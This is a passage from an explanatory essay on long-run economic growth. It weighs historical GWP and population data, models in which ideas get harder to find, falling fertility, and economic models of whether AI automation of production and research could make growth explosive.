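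To get from population to GWP, researchers need income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman assumed $400 a year, roughly subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. So in his series income falls slightly, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised average income in Europe.

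DeLong instead took the relationship between income per person and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and projected it backward. His estimates of income per person rise from $404 to $494 during the first millennium, whereas Maddison's later estimates fall slightly. Both methods calculate ancient GWP by multiplying a guess about population by an income figure that changes little.

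HYDE, a historical population database for climate modelling, gives rough margins of error of 1% in either direction for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. It doesn't give a confidence level for these margins.

Errors this large can create or erase an acceleration. With DeLong's population figures, growth averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.06% from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 50% larger than he lists, which is well within the 75% margin, the averages become 0.04% and 0.03%, so growth slowed.

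The broad differences in growth between eras hold despite the uncertainty in the data. Population growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 averages about 0.04% a year, and halving or doubling the estimate of the starting population leaves it between 0.03% and 0.05%. Modern growth in output is dozens of times faster than that. Foragers must on average have multiplied more slowly than farmers, because ten thousand people growing by only 0.01% a year would become ten billion within 140,000 years. The data cannot establish whether growth rose gradually within the farming era. The same uncertainty weakens some evidence against smooth acceleration, such as the apparent slowdown in the first millennium CE.

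### Garfinkel's challenge

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel compared smooth acceleration with a single change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that Roodman's test had left out. He also checked the sources and found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

He fitted the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE onward, adding the later ones step by step. His estimate of B was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave long intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that figure, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

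Garfinkel stopped the data early because a single step up in the growth rate can also produce a positive B. If population stood still until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, fitting the growth equation to the whole period would give a positive B. Kremer's high estimate for the full series is therefore evidence that growth rose, but it can't show whether the rise was gradual or came in steps.

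The results don't show that growth was constant before 1700, either. For data up to that year, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth but also acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel describes many of the data points as close to armchair guesses and gives his own regressions little weight.

He also looked at newer population estimates based on radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count how many human remains, pieces of charcoal and similar finds date from each period, and correct for the tendency of older material to disappear. Many of the regional curves rise sharply, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and then flatten or decline. That looks more like a step than a smooth curve. But people who change how they live also leave different remains, so some of the rise could reflect a change in habits rather than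 population growth.

Garfinkel leans toward a step mainly because of economic historians' accounts of how economies worked. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much energy each person could use. Fossil fuels removed that limit. He also points to North and South Korea, where growth rates may have differed tenfold for much of their history although the countries were otherwise alike in many ways. If bad institutions can hold back a modern economy that much, other barriers could have held back every economy before 1700, and growth could have jumped when those barriers fell.

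### When English growth began

England has much better records than the world as a whole. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated England's productivity, meaning the output from given inputs, for each decade from 1250 to 1870. They worked mainly from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period.

In their simplest model, land is fixed, so wages fall as population rises:

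w = φ + a − α · l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and population, φ is a constant, and α measures how steeply wages fall. The Black Death provides an estimate of α, because it killed so many people so quickly that the wage changes around it reveal the slope. Any later change in wages that population doesn't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered. In 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which is possible in this model only if productivity grows.

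The table gives productivity growth per decade, with 95% ranges for the preferred version.

| Version of the model | 1250–1590 | 1600–1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land matters less after 1760 (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

All three versions have growth starting in about 1600, but the size of the later increase depends on how they treat land. In the preferred version, steam power made the economy much less dependent on land, and Bouscasse and colleagues count this change separately from productivity. The simpler versions include it in productivity. The distinction matters little for whether total growth jumped, because output accelerated either way.

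The step view fits well with the three centuries without measurable growth before growth clearly began. But growth began long before steam power, and then rose a second time. The model also assigns one average rate to each period, so even a gradual rise would look like steps.

Slow growth before 1600 also remains possible. The top of the range, 1% a decade, would support population growth of nearly 0.2% a year, about twice the world average between 1000 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the slow progress implied by Kremer's population data for 1200 to 1500 is within their range. Their estimates are evidence against visible acceleration in medieval England, but they cannot distinguish zero growth from the very slow growth that Kremer's theory predicts.

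*Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) found similar dates with a different model, in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. That amount became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these steps, the percentage growth rate falls because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) reports strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If this pattern holds, steps are more frequent than in Hanson's scheme but much smaller, and none has brought growth close to 30% a year.

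### The dispute over Garfinkel's essay

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the population figures from the year 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to reveal any acceleration. He argued that people who discard those figures should return to whichever view they found more plausible beforehand, which for him was smooth acceleration with a lot of randomness.

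Christiano's main reason was that three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one curve. Someone who starts out thinking the two kinds of model are equally likely must divide the probability of steps among many combinations of dates and growth rates, so each combination starts with only a little. To be equally credible, the step model must then fit the data better. He thought it fitted terribly after 1500, when growth rose over several centuries and the data are most reliable.

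Garfinkel answered that simplicity is only one consideration. He gave at least as much weight to historians' accounts, the large differences between farming and industrial economies, and the gaps between modern countries. His reply is reasonable because Christiano's argument applies mainly to Hanson's exact curves. A change that took two or three centuries to spread around the world doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening.

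They also disagreed about China, which had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced. If larger populations have more ideas, we might expect industry to have begun there. Christiano thought China might well have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, and noted that its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel attributed that growth largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grow on poor land. He cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano considered a delay of 500 years ordinary noise on this timescale. He may be right, but a model that allows for so much noise is very hard to refute with any one country's history.

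Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, explained how steady invention could look like a step up in growth. An improvement raises total output only in proportion to the size of the industry it affects. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed measured growth, because most of the economy was farming. The same advance would have raised growth noticeably once manufacturing made up a large share of the economy.

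Roodman objected, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, that much of it tested Kremer's strict prediction that B equals 1. Rejecting that value doesn't reject a B of 0.55, under which growth still accelerates. Garfinkel agreed that the more important question is whether B is above zero, and accepted that he had never stated what evidence would confirm the hypothesis. Roodman granted that accelerations may be episodic, since his own model had failed to predict the surge in output by 1820. He put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

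### What past steps imply about another

Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would resemble earlier ones, both in how much faster it grew and in how much the economy expanded before it arrived. In his CES model, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before. The industrial mode's doubling time was 6.3 years, so a similar speedup would give a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even if it doubled only every 2.3 weeks, the economy would become almost seven million times larger in a year. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 reaches that growth rate only about six weeks before it diverges.

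This precision is misleading. Only two of the three multiples compare one period of economic growth with another, because the third compares growth among foragers with growth in the size of the largest animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson's four-mode version gives doubling times between 0.05 and 4 years. A doubling time of 4 years means growth of 19% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

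The dates are even less certain. Hanson got ten possible dates for the next step, from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model and on what he assumed to be similar between modes. Three of them had already passed when he wrote. He tested the models by fitting them to data ending in 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The CES version predicted 22-fold because it dated the industrial transition 40 years too late. But industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a new mode before it began.

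In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the projection a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for modes to follow any pattern. He thinks a history of separate modes would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth without changing his main conclusions. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps would by themselves suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, but that estimate has no deadline, so it doesn't give the chance of a jump this century.

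A rough estimate of the chance of another step by 2100 depends heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. If farming and industry were two random steps in 12,000 years, and steps are equally likely in any year, the chance of another between 2026 and 2100 is about 1%. If steps are instead equally likely in each doubling of output, the chance is about one in three, because GWP doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in Roodman's series and would double about three more times by 2100 at 3% growth. Christiano favours counting in doublings because he expects growth to change on a timescale set by its current speed. That is plausible if a larger economy produces more attempts at finding a new way to grow, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

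Total growth may also give little warning of a new growth mode. Hanson expected a new mode to exist as a small, fast-growing activity well before it affected the whole economy. As an example, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In Christiano's similar example for AI, an automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later.

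## The view that growth will stay steady or slow down

Growth at the frontier has hardly changed since the late 19th century. Davidson notes only one real departure from the 2% trend in the United States, the Great Depression. Growth at that rate multiplies income about twentyfold in 150 years. Over that time Americans got electricity, cars, computers and the internet, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate.

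This record is the strongest argument for continuity. The figures are much more reliable than those for ancient times, and they come from an economy in which richer people no longer have more children. Anyone who expects AI to make growth ten times faster has to explain why it would do what electricity and computers did not. But the trend is less regular in England and western Europe, and we can't tell from a trend alone how long it will last. That depends on what has kept growth steady, and the leading explanation implies that growth will slow.

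### Growth from a rising number of researchers

The economist Charles Jones proposed this explanation in 1995. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a simple version. Economists call it a semi-endogenous growth model, because technology improves through research inside the model, while the population that supplies the researchers comes from outside it. The equation for new ideas is

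growth rate of technology = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research input, usually the number of researchers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of them repeat what others are doing. The exponent β is research difficulty. With λ at 1, it is the percentage by which research input must rise for each 1% rise in technology if technology is to keep growing at the same rate.

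Suppose β is 3. When technology has doubled, the same number of researchers improve it only an eighth as fast in percentage terms, so keeping up the old rate takes eight times as many of them. Growth is steady only if research input grows fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. With λ at 1, this gives

long-run growth of technology = growth of research input / β

If research input grows by 3% a year and β is 3, technology grows by 1% a year. A one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress for a while, but the extra progress makes the next ideas harder to find, so growth drifts back to its old rate. Jones compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

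Because ideas are non-rival, income per person in the long run depends on the total number of researchers. That number can grow faster than the population for a long time, but not forever, because the share of people who are researchers can't exceed 100%. Once that share stops rising, growth in income per person depends on population growth.

### How much harder ideas are getting

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero, as many earlier growth models had assumed. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could produce constant percentage growth, and more researchers would mean faster growth. They compared research effort with productivity growth for the whole American economy and for individual products, industries and firms.

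In the United States, research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. If λ is 1, the economy-wide β is about 3.1. In Roodman's notation, β is 1 − φ, so φ is about −2, somewhat less negative than his estimate of −3 for similar data.

The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the end of the period the paper covers, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. β for chips is still only about 0.2, the lowest value in the paper, because the extra researchers achieved a very large total improvement, with density rising by 35% a year for decades. For corn and soybeans, β is about 6 or 7. An economy that came to depend more on technologies like chips might therefore have a β lower than 3.

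Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, doubts that constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to productivity, the percentage falls as the total grows, even though ideas are no harder to find in any ordinary sense. But a fixed amount per researcher would give a β of 1. With a β of 3, the absolute amount each researcher adds falls to a quarter of its previous level every time technology doubles, so changing the benchmark removes only part of the decline.

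Researchers are also hard to count. Jones thinks official figures leave out a lot of work that should count, such as the effort of starting a new kind of firm. It also isn't clear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research should count toward American growth. If true research effort has grown half as fast as the measured figure, β is 1.5 instead of 3. λ is uncertain too, but that matters less for forecasts, because a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 fits the same growth rates as a λ of 1 with a β of 3, and both give the same long-run growth from a given increase in research.

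The choice of products may also bias the case studies, because progress on an established product can slow while researchers move on to new products that are easier to improve. The estimate for the whole economy should include the gains from those new products, at least where productivity statistics capture them, and it still shows a sharp decline in research productivity. The exact value of β is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that it is above zero is strong.

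### Why past growth overstates future growth

Jones estimated the sources of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since 1950. Machines and buildings added almost nothing, because capital grew only about as fast as output.

| Source | Points of growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |
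| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 | Gains end when nothing is misallocated |
| More of the population in research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None while the population keeps growing |

He based the education figure on schooling rising by slightly under a year per decade in the 20th century, and on each extra year raising a worker's output by 5–7%. The figure for better use of people comes mainly from research on declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. It is a rough guess, since other studies find that the allocation of some resources has worsened.

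The split between population and the research share is rougher still. The last two rows of the table add up to the 1 point of growth that comes from ideas. Jones assumed that the labour force grows by 1% a year and that income rises by 1% for each 3% rise in researchers (a β of 3). On these assumptions, population growth explains a third of a point, and the rising research share explains the other two thirds.

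On these numbers, more than 80% of recent growth came from changes that must eventually stop. If population kept growing by 1% a year after those changes stopped, income per person would grow by only about 0.3% a year. Growth would fall to that level gradually. Jones calculates that with β at 3 and a fixed share of people in research, technology growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%. With the β for chips, it would take about two centuries.

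### What population projections imply

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the 2013 projections. Most of the population growth projected before 2054 comes from today's young population, many of whom have yet to have children.

The table applies the equation for new ideas to this projection. It starts from the 1% a year that Jones attributes to ideas, keeps β at 3 and λ at 1, and assumes the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population.

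| Year | World population | Population growth | Income growth from new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| 2046 | 9.5 billion | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2084 | 10.3 billion | about zero | 0.4% |
| 2100 | 10.2 billion | slightly negative | 0.3% |

By 2100, technology would be about 54% better than today, compared with about 110% if it kept improving by 1% a year. Adding the two growth columns gives GWP growth of 1.8% for 2026 and about 0.3% for 2100, excluding catch-up, education and the other sources of growth. Most of the decline comes from assuming that the research share stops rising, since population growth of 0.83% was already far below the 3% growth in researchers needed for steady progress.

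Growth is still above zero in 2084 because researchers keep making discoveries even after their number stops rising. With a constant number of researchers, technology follows the general growth equation with B = −β, so it grows sub-exponentially. If the growth rate starts at 1% and β is 3, it halves in 33 years and falls to a third of its original level in 67.

Population may also peak much earlier than the UN expects. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak in 2056. They think that in 2026 world fertility probably fell below replacement, the level that keeps population constant in the long run. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they also found country-specific downward trends in 219 of 236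 countries, and no sign of levelling off in any of the 219.

Their date is close to the one in a low-fertility UN scenario. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) reports that population in this scenario peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Using that path in the same calculation lowers idea-driven growth in 2100 only from 0.34% to 0.26%. The share of people who do research therefore matters more to living standards this century than which population forecast is right, although a smaller population would directly lower total output.

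### An empty planet

The disagreement about population matters far more after 2100. If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage every year, Jones shows that technology never rises above a fixed ceiling. With λ at 1, the ceiling is

A* = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/η)^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's technology, g₀ is its present growth rate and η (eta) is the rate at which the number of researchers declines. If technology is growing by 1% a year, the number of researchers falls by 1% a year and β is 3, the ceiling is only 59% above today's level. If the number falls by 0.5% a year, it is 91% above.

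The result holds even if ideas don't get harder to find. When β is zero, the ceiling becomes A₀ · e^(g₀/η), or about 2.7 times today's level for a 1% decline. Because the population is shrinking, people will spend only a finite number of years on research and make a finite number of discoveries. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population falls toward zero.

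A small difference in family size therefore has a very large effect in the long run. In the model, population and living standards both grow without limit if families have 2.2 children on average, but population vanishes if they have 1.9. The second result assumes that birth rates stay below replacement forever, so it isn't a forecast for any particular date. In the UN's main projection, population decline has barely begun by 2100.

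### How far more researchers could offset the slowdown

The world has plenty of people who could become researchers. Jones estimates from OECD data that fewer than 10 million people work full-time in research, or one or two in every thousand. Keeping idea-driven growth at 1% a year until 2100 with β at 3 would take about nine times as many researchers, which would still be less than 1% of the projected population. Sustaining it for another century would take a further twentyfold increase, to more than a sixth of everyone alive. Adding researchers could therefore keep growth steady this century without AI, but not for long after that.

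Many of the new researchers could come from China, India and other countries where talented people have had few chances to do research. Jones thinks the number of researchers worldwide could rise by a factor of three to seven as these countries develop, which would eventually raise incomes by 44–91%. If half of that income gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

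Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add as much as 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the United States over the next century. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Rich countries also miss talent among children from poor neighbourhoods, who seldom meet inventors. If the gains from poorer countries and from women were both at the top of their ranges, they would roughly offset the decline in the table but would not make growth accelerate.

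The number of researchers has kept growing quickly only because of China. In the United States, growth in research employment slowed from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–2018, and in the OECD it slowed from 4.1% to 2.8%. When Jones adds China and Russia, growth slows only from 3.2% in the first period, which here starts in 1991, to 3.0% in the second. That rate would be enough to keep technology growing by 1% a year. He is unsure how fully to count Chinese research, because some of it went into catching up with existing technology.

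Education has less scope to raise growth than it once did. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in school, twice as long as those born in the 1880s, but years of schooling have since levelled off. Poorer countries have more room to improve, although much of the benefit would be catch-up growth.

Better training could substitute for growth in the number of researchers only if each generation's skills kept rising by a constant percentage. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, this happens because people gain skill at a rate proportional to the skill they already have. Jones points out that the model implies that a child whose parents have twice the skills of another child's parents would learn twice as much per hour of school. He sees essentially no evidence for this.

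### The case for constant growth

Jones expects growth to slow because he treats each past source of growth as temporary. But American growth stayed near 2% while schooling, the number of researchers and the share of women in work all changed greatly. In his account, it is partly luck that these changes added up to steady growth. Someone who expects steady growth to continue can reasonably suspect that some unknown mechanism kept growth near 2%, and that this mechanism will replace old sources of growth as they run out.

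Economists have had trouble finding such a mechanism. Like Roodman's four-input model, most models in which growth comes from within the economy produce a constant rate only if one parameter takes an exact value. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, β has to be exactly zero. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of these models needs such a "knife-edge" condition.

Jones's model needs population to grow at a constant rate, which he considers a more natural assumption. Living things reproduce in proportion to their number, as when one cell becomes two and then four. But this makes the growth rate constant only if family size is constant too, and the world average has fallen from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024. The assumption is good enough to explain much of past growth but gives no reason to expect growth to stay steady.

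Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) presents a model in which growth stays constant without the knife-edge condition that a parameter take an exact value. Research in the model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But a growing economy also attracts new firms, which spreads research across more firms. Market incentives bring in new firms at just the rate that keeps growth constant.

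Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. First, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas in many industries a few large firms have become more dominant. Second, if a government banned new firms, output would reach infinity in a finite time, so the freedom to start firms would be enormously harmful in the long run. Models of this family also assume that ideas are not getting harder to find within a single firm or product line, but Bloom and colleagues found the opposite nearly everywhere they looked.

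Peretto may still be right that something in the economy pushes growth back toward a steady rate. Another possibility, which Oded Galor and David Weil suggested in 2000, is that slower growth leads people to have more children, which eventually speeds growth up again. Recent experience doesn't look much like this. Productivity in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, yet both countries had only about 1.3 births per woman in the late 2010s. Davidson concludes that Peretto's model slightly raises the chance of exponential growth in the long run.

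He thinks there is about a 75% chance that recent steady growth ultimately came from a growing population, as in Jones's model. If that is right and advanced AI doesn't arrive, sub-exponential growth is the best-supported forecast for this century. More researchers from poorer countries could delay the slowdown for decades, and steady growth remains possible. But none of the mechanisms in this part of the debate would make growth accelerate again as it did in earlier centuries.

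The forecast depends on research input growing slowly, which it does because researchers are people. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that limit. Ideas would still get harder to find, so with β at 3, technology growth of 30% a year would need research input to grow by about 90% a year.

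## The view that advanced AI would restart acceleration

Davidson argues that AI able to do workers' jobs would make labour an accumulable input again. Anyone who wanted more researchers could buy more computers and run more copies of the AI. These copies would have ideas that raise output, and some of the extra output would pay for more AI systems. Growth would then accelerate again, as it did when higher output led to more people.

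Davidson also reaches this conclusion without using ancient data. Economists have built many models to explain the steady growth of the past century, and he asked what these models imply if capital can substitute very effectively for labour. They typically predict explosive growth in that case. Readers who distrust population figures from before 1700 can therefore still accept the argument if they accept its premise that AI could do nearly all human work, including physical work.

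### The threshold for acceleration

A simple model shows how much of that work AI would have to take over before growth accelerated. Output is

Y = A · K^a

where A is technology and K is the stock of everything that investment can build up. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^a. At present K is mostly machines and buildings, and a is about 0.35, close to capital's share of income. Workers contribute the remaining 0.65, but the equation leaves them out because their number doesn't respond to output.

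Fixed shares of output go to new capital and to research. Technology, A, follows the earlier equation for new ideas, with λ = 1 and research input R measured as spending. A^β therefore rises each year by an amount proportional to R, which makes A proportional to the world's cumulative research spending raised to the power 1/β. If β is 4, doubling cumulative research spending improves technology by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19.

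Now suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its accumulated research. Output rises by a factor of 2^(a + 1/β), so a + 1/β is the r in the formula B = 1 − 1/r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, which makes the threshold

a + 1/β > 1

Roodman's φ of −3 for American research spending corresponds to a β of 4. The table uses that value, and its figures are calculations rather than published estimates.

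| Work that AI can do | a | a + 1/β | Output after both stocks double | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so only capital accumulates | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.5 times as much | −0.67 |
| 62% of labour's contribution | 0.75 | 1.00 | twice as much | 0 |
| All of it | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.4 times as much | 0.20 |

If β is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, AI would need to take over only about half of labour's contribution. They measure research input in researchers instead of dollars, and researchers' pay tends to rise as technology improves, which may partly explain why the two values differ. AI systems aren't paid more as the economy gets richer, so the lower value could be the better guide once machines do the research.

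Passing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth explosive. Even when AI does everything, B is only 0.2, and at that value growth would take 150 years to rise from 3% to 30%. But growth might start from a higher rate than 3%. Machines that can do every job can also build more machines, so growth could jump as soon as they become cheap enough to use. Whether growth passes 30% this century may depend more on the size of that jump than on the acceleration after it.

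### Automation one task at a time

AI is unlikely to take over all work at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model production as many tasks, some of which machines can do. Trammell and Korinek set out a simplified version of this model in their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023).

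In this version every task matters, and extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little work on another. Economists measure how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which here is below 1. Let b be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. When capital is plentiful, machines do all of those tasks and workers concentrate on the rest. As capital becomes more and more plentiful, output approaches

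L · (1 − b)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of workers. If σ is one half, the exponent is −2, so halving the fraction of tasks left to people quadruples the output that the economy can reach.

If automation spreads to some tasks and then stops, output rises to a new level and the boost to growth ends. If machines instead take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, output grows exponentially. If σ is one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth, which matches the long-run American rate. After a century of this, people would still do 37% of the original tasks. So more than a hundred years of automation could have occurred alongside steady growth, and rapid automation by AI wouldn't necessarily raise the growth rate either.

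Complete automation is different because no human task remains to limit output. The economy can then grow as fast as machines can produce more machines. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that this change can come before machines take over every task. If the number of tasks machines can do grows faster than the supply of machines, some people go on doing work that a machine could do. While this lasts, an extra machine can replace a person directly, and output can grow as it would under complete automation.

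New kinds of work could delay complete automation. Nobody worked as a web developer or data scientist a century ago, and Trammell and Korinek think a count of existing tasks may therefore make full automation look closer than it is. But they point out that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Machines that matched all these abilities could do the new jobs too.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also apply automation to research. If σ equals 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, and partial automation can be enough for acceleration. The condition, which Trammell and Korinek derive in a slightly different form, is

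α + ξ/β > 1

Here α is capital's exponent in producing goods and ξ (xi) is its exponent in research. The earlier threshold is the special case where ξ is 1, so research input rises in proportion to spending. While people still do most research, ξ is far lower, because a bigger budget doesn't by itself create more people able to do it.

### Automating production, research or both

The effect on growth depends on which part of the economy AI automates. Suppose machines can do all production, but technology improves at the same rate as before. The growth rate then equals the share of output that people save times the output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If technology improves by 1% a year, the growth rate rises by about 1% of its value each year. Growth would take 110 years to rise from 10% to 30%. Output grows super-exponentially on this path but never becomes infinite.

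People might save less as they grew richer, which would slow the building of machines. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration. Saving would fall that quickly only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer, whatever the return on saving.

Natural resources are a more serious limit. In the version with land, resources receive a constant 5% of income, about the most they receive today, and remain essential to production. Automation then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and output grows in the long run at 20 times the rate of technology. Before automation, output per person grows at 1.5 times that rate, so a technology trend that now supports 2% growth would support about 27%. Growth would be close to the explosive threshold, but it would be exponential because limited land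 would keep it from continuing to accelerate.

Employers could also automate production without a sudden fall in the price of robots. If machines can do every job at some cost, and wages keep rising, machines will eventually be cheaper than workers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, but this argument doesn't establish when, and wages that rise by 2% a year take 116 years to rise tenfold.

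If AI automates research while production still needs people, acceleration is much less certain. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1%, which pays for about 1% more machines to do research. With β at about 3, keeping technology growing at the same rate would take about 3% more research, so the feedback supplies only a third of what is needed and weakens with each round. In the long run, automating research raises growth in income per person only from a third of the population growth rate to a half, and it makes no lasting difference if population is constant.

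The short-run effect could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The number the chips could run was doubling about every ten months, much faster than any growth in the number of scientists. That expansion could last for years before the cost of chips became a large part of the economy.

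Automated research might also run into diminishing returns more slowly than human research. This depends on λ/β, the returns from adding researchers divided by research difficulty. Extra spending on human research has to go to separate minds, which communicate slowly. AI systems could combine their resources into larger minds, and laboratories could copy the best researcher instead of hiring less able ones. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three-fifths instead of one-third if growth in the number of researchers hadn't lowered their average ability. That is still below the 1 needed for research alone to cause acceleration. However, λ/β is about 5 for chips, and some estimates for software are also above 1.

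Other considerations favour a lower value. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. AI may also need data that only real economic activity produces. Firms have less reason to pay for a discovery if a better one will replace it within weeks. Aghion, Jones and Jones constructed a case in which automating part of research slows growth, because AI speeds up one of two stages of development and so shortens the period in which a firm can profit from the other. Acceleration remains possible, but a large supply of virtual researchers would not guarantee it.

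The table summarises the survey's main growth results.

| What AI automates | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology improves steadily | The growth rate keeps rising, but output stays finite |
| Production | Resources keep a fixed share of income | Much faster, then steady |
| Research | λ/β below 1 | Faster only if population grows |
| Research | λ/β above 1 | Diverges, as in the growth equation with B above zero |
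| Both | Ideas get harder to find, resources keep a small share | Diverges if capital has more than a negligible role in research |

The last row is the automated economy that Davidson describes. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to eventually slow its growth, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

### How fast AI workers could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make three arguments for explosive growth. One uses the threshold inequality a + λ/β > 1. With λ/β at 0.32, growth accelerates at any a above 0.68. A second copy of the economy should double output, which would make a equal to 1, so growth would accelerate even with considerably diminishing returns to scale. They concede that institutions may matter more for growth than these models allow, in which case a larger workforce would raise growth less.

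Another of their arguments needs no acceleration in technology. Output comes from workers and capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and technology never improves. People invest part of output in AI workers and part in ordinary capital. The AI workforce then grows at a steady rate, which is higher when people save more and when AI workers cost less. Erdil and Besiroglu find that long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if

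c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save.

They estimate c from the cost of computing. The human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so matching a brain takes about $15,000 of hardware. At that price, a saving rate of 20%, ordinary for a Western country and low by East Asian standards, is enough. Delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers reduce growth only slightly.

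In their model, growth is proportional to s/c^0.7 when depreciation is small. The table uses this relationship to show how strongly growth depends on the price of an AI worker.

| Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth with a 20% saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% | 65% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
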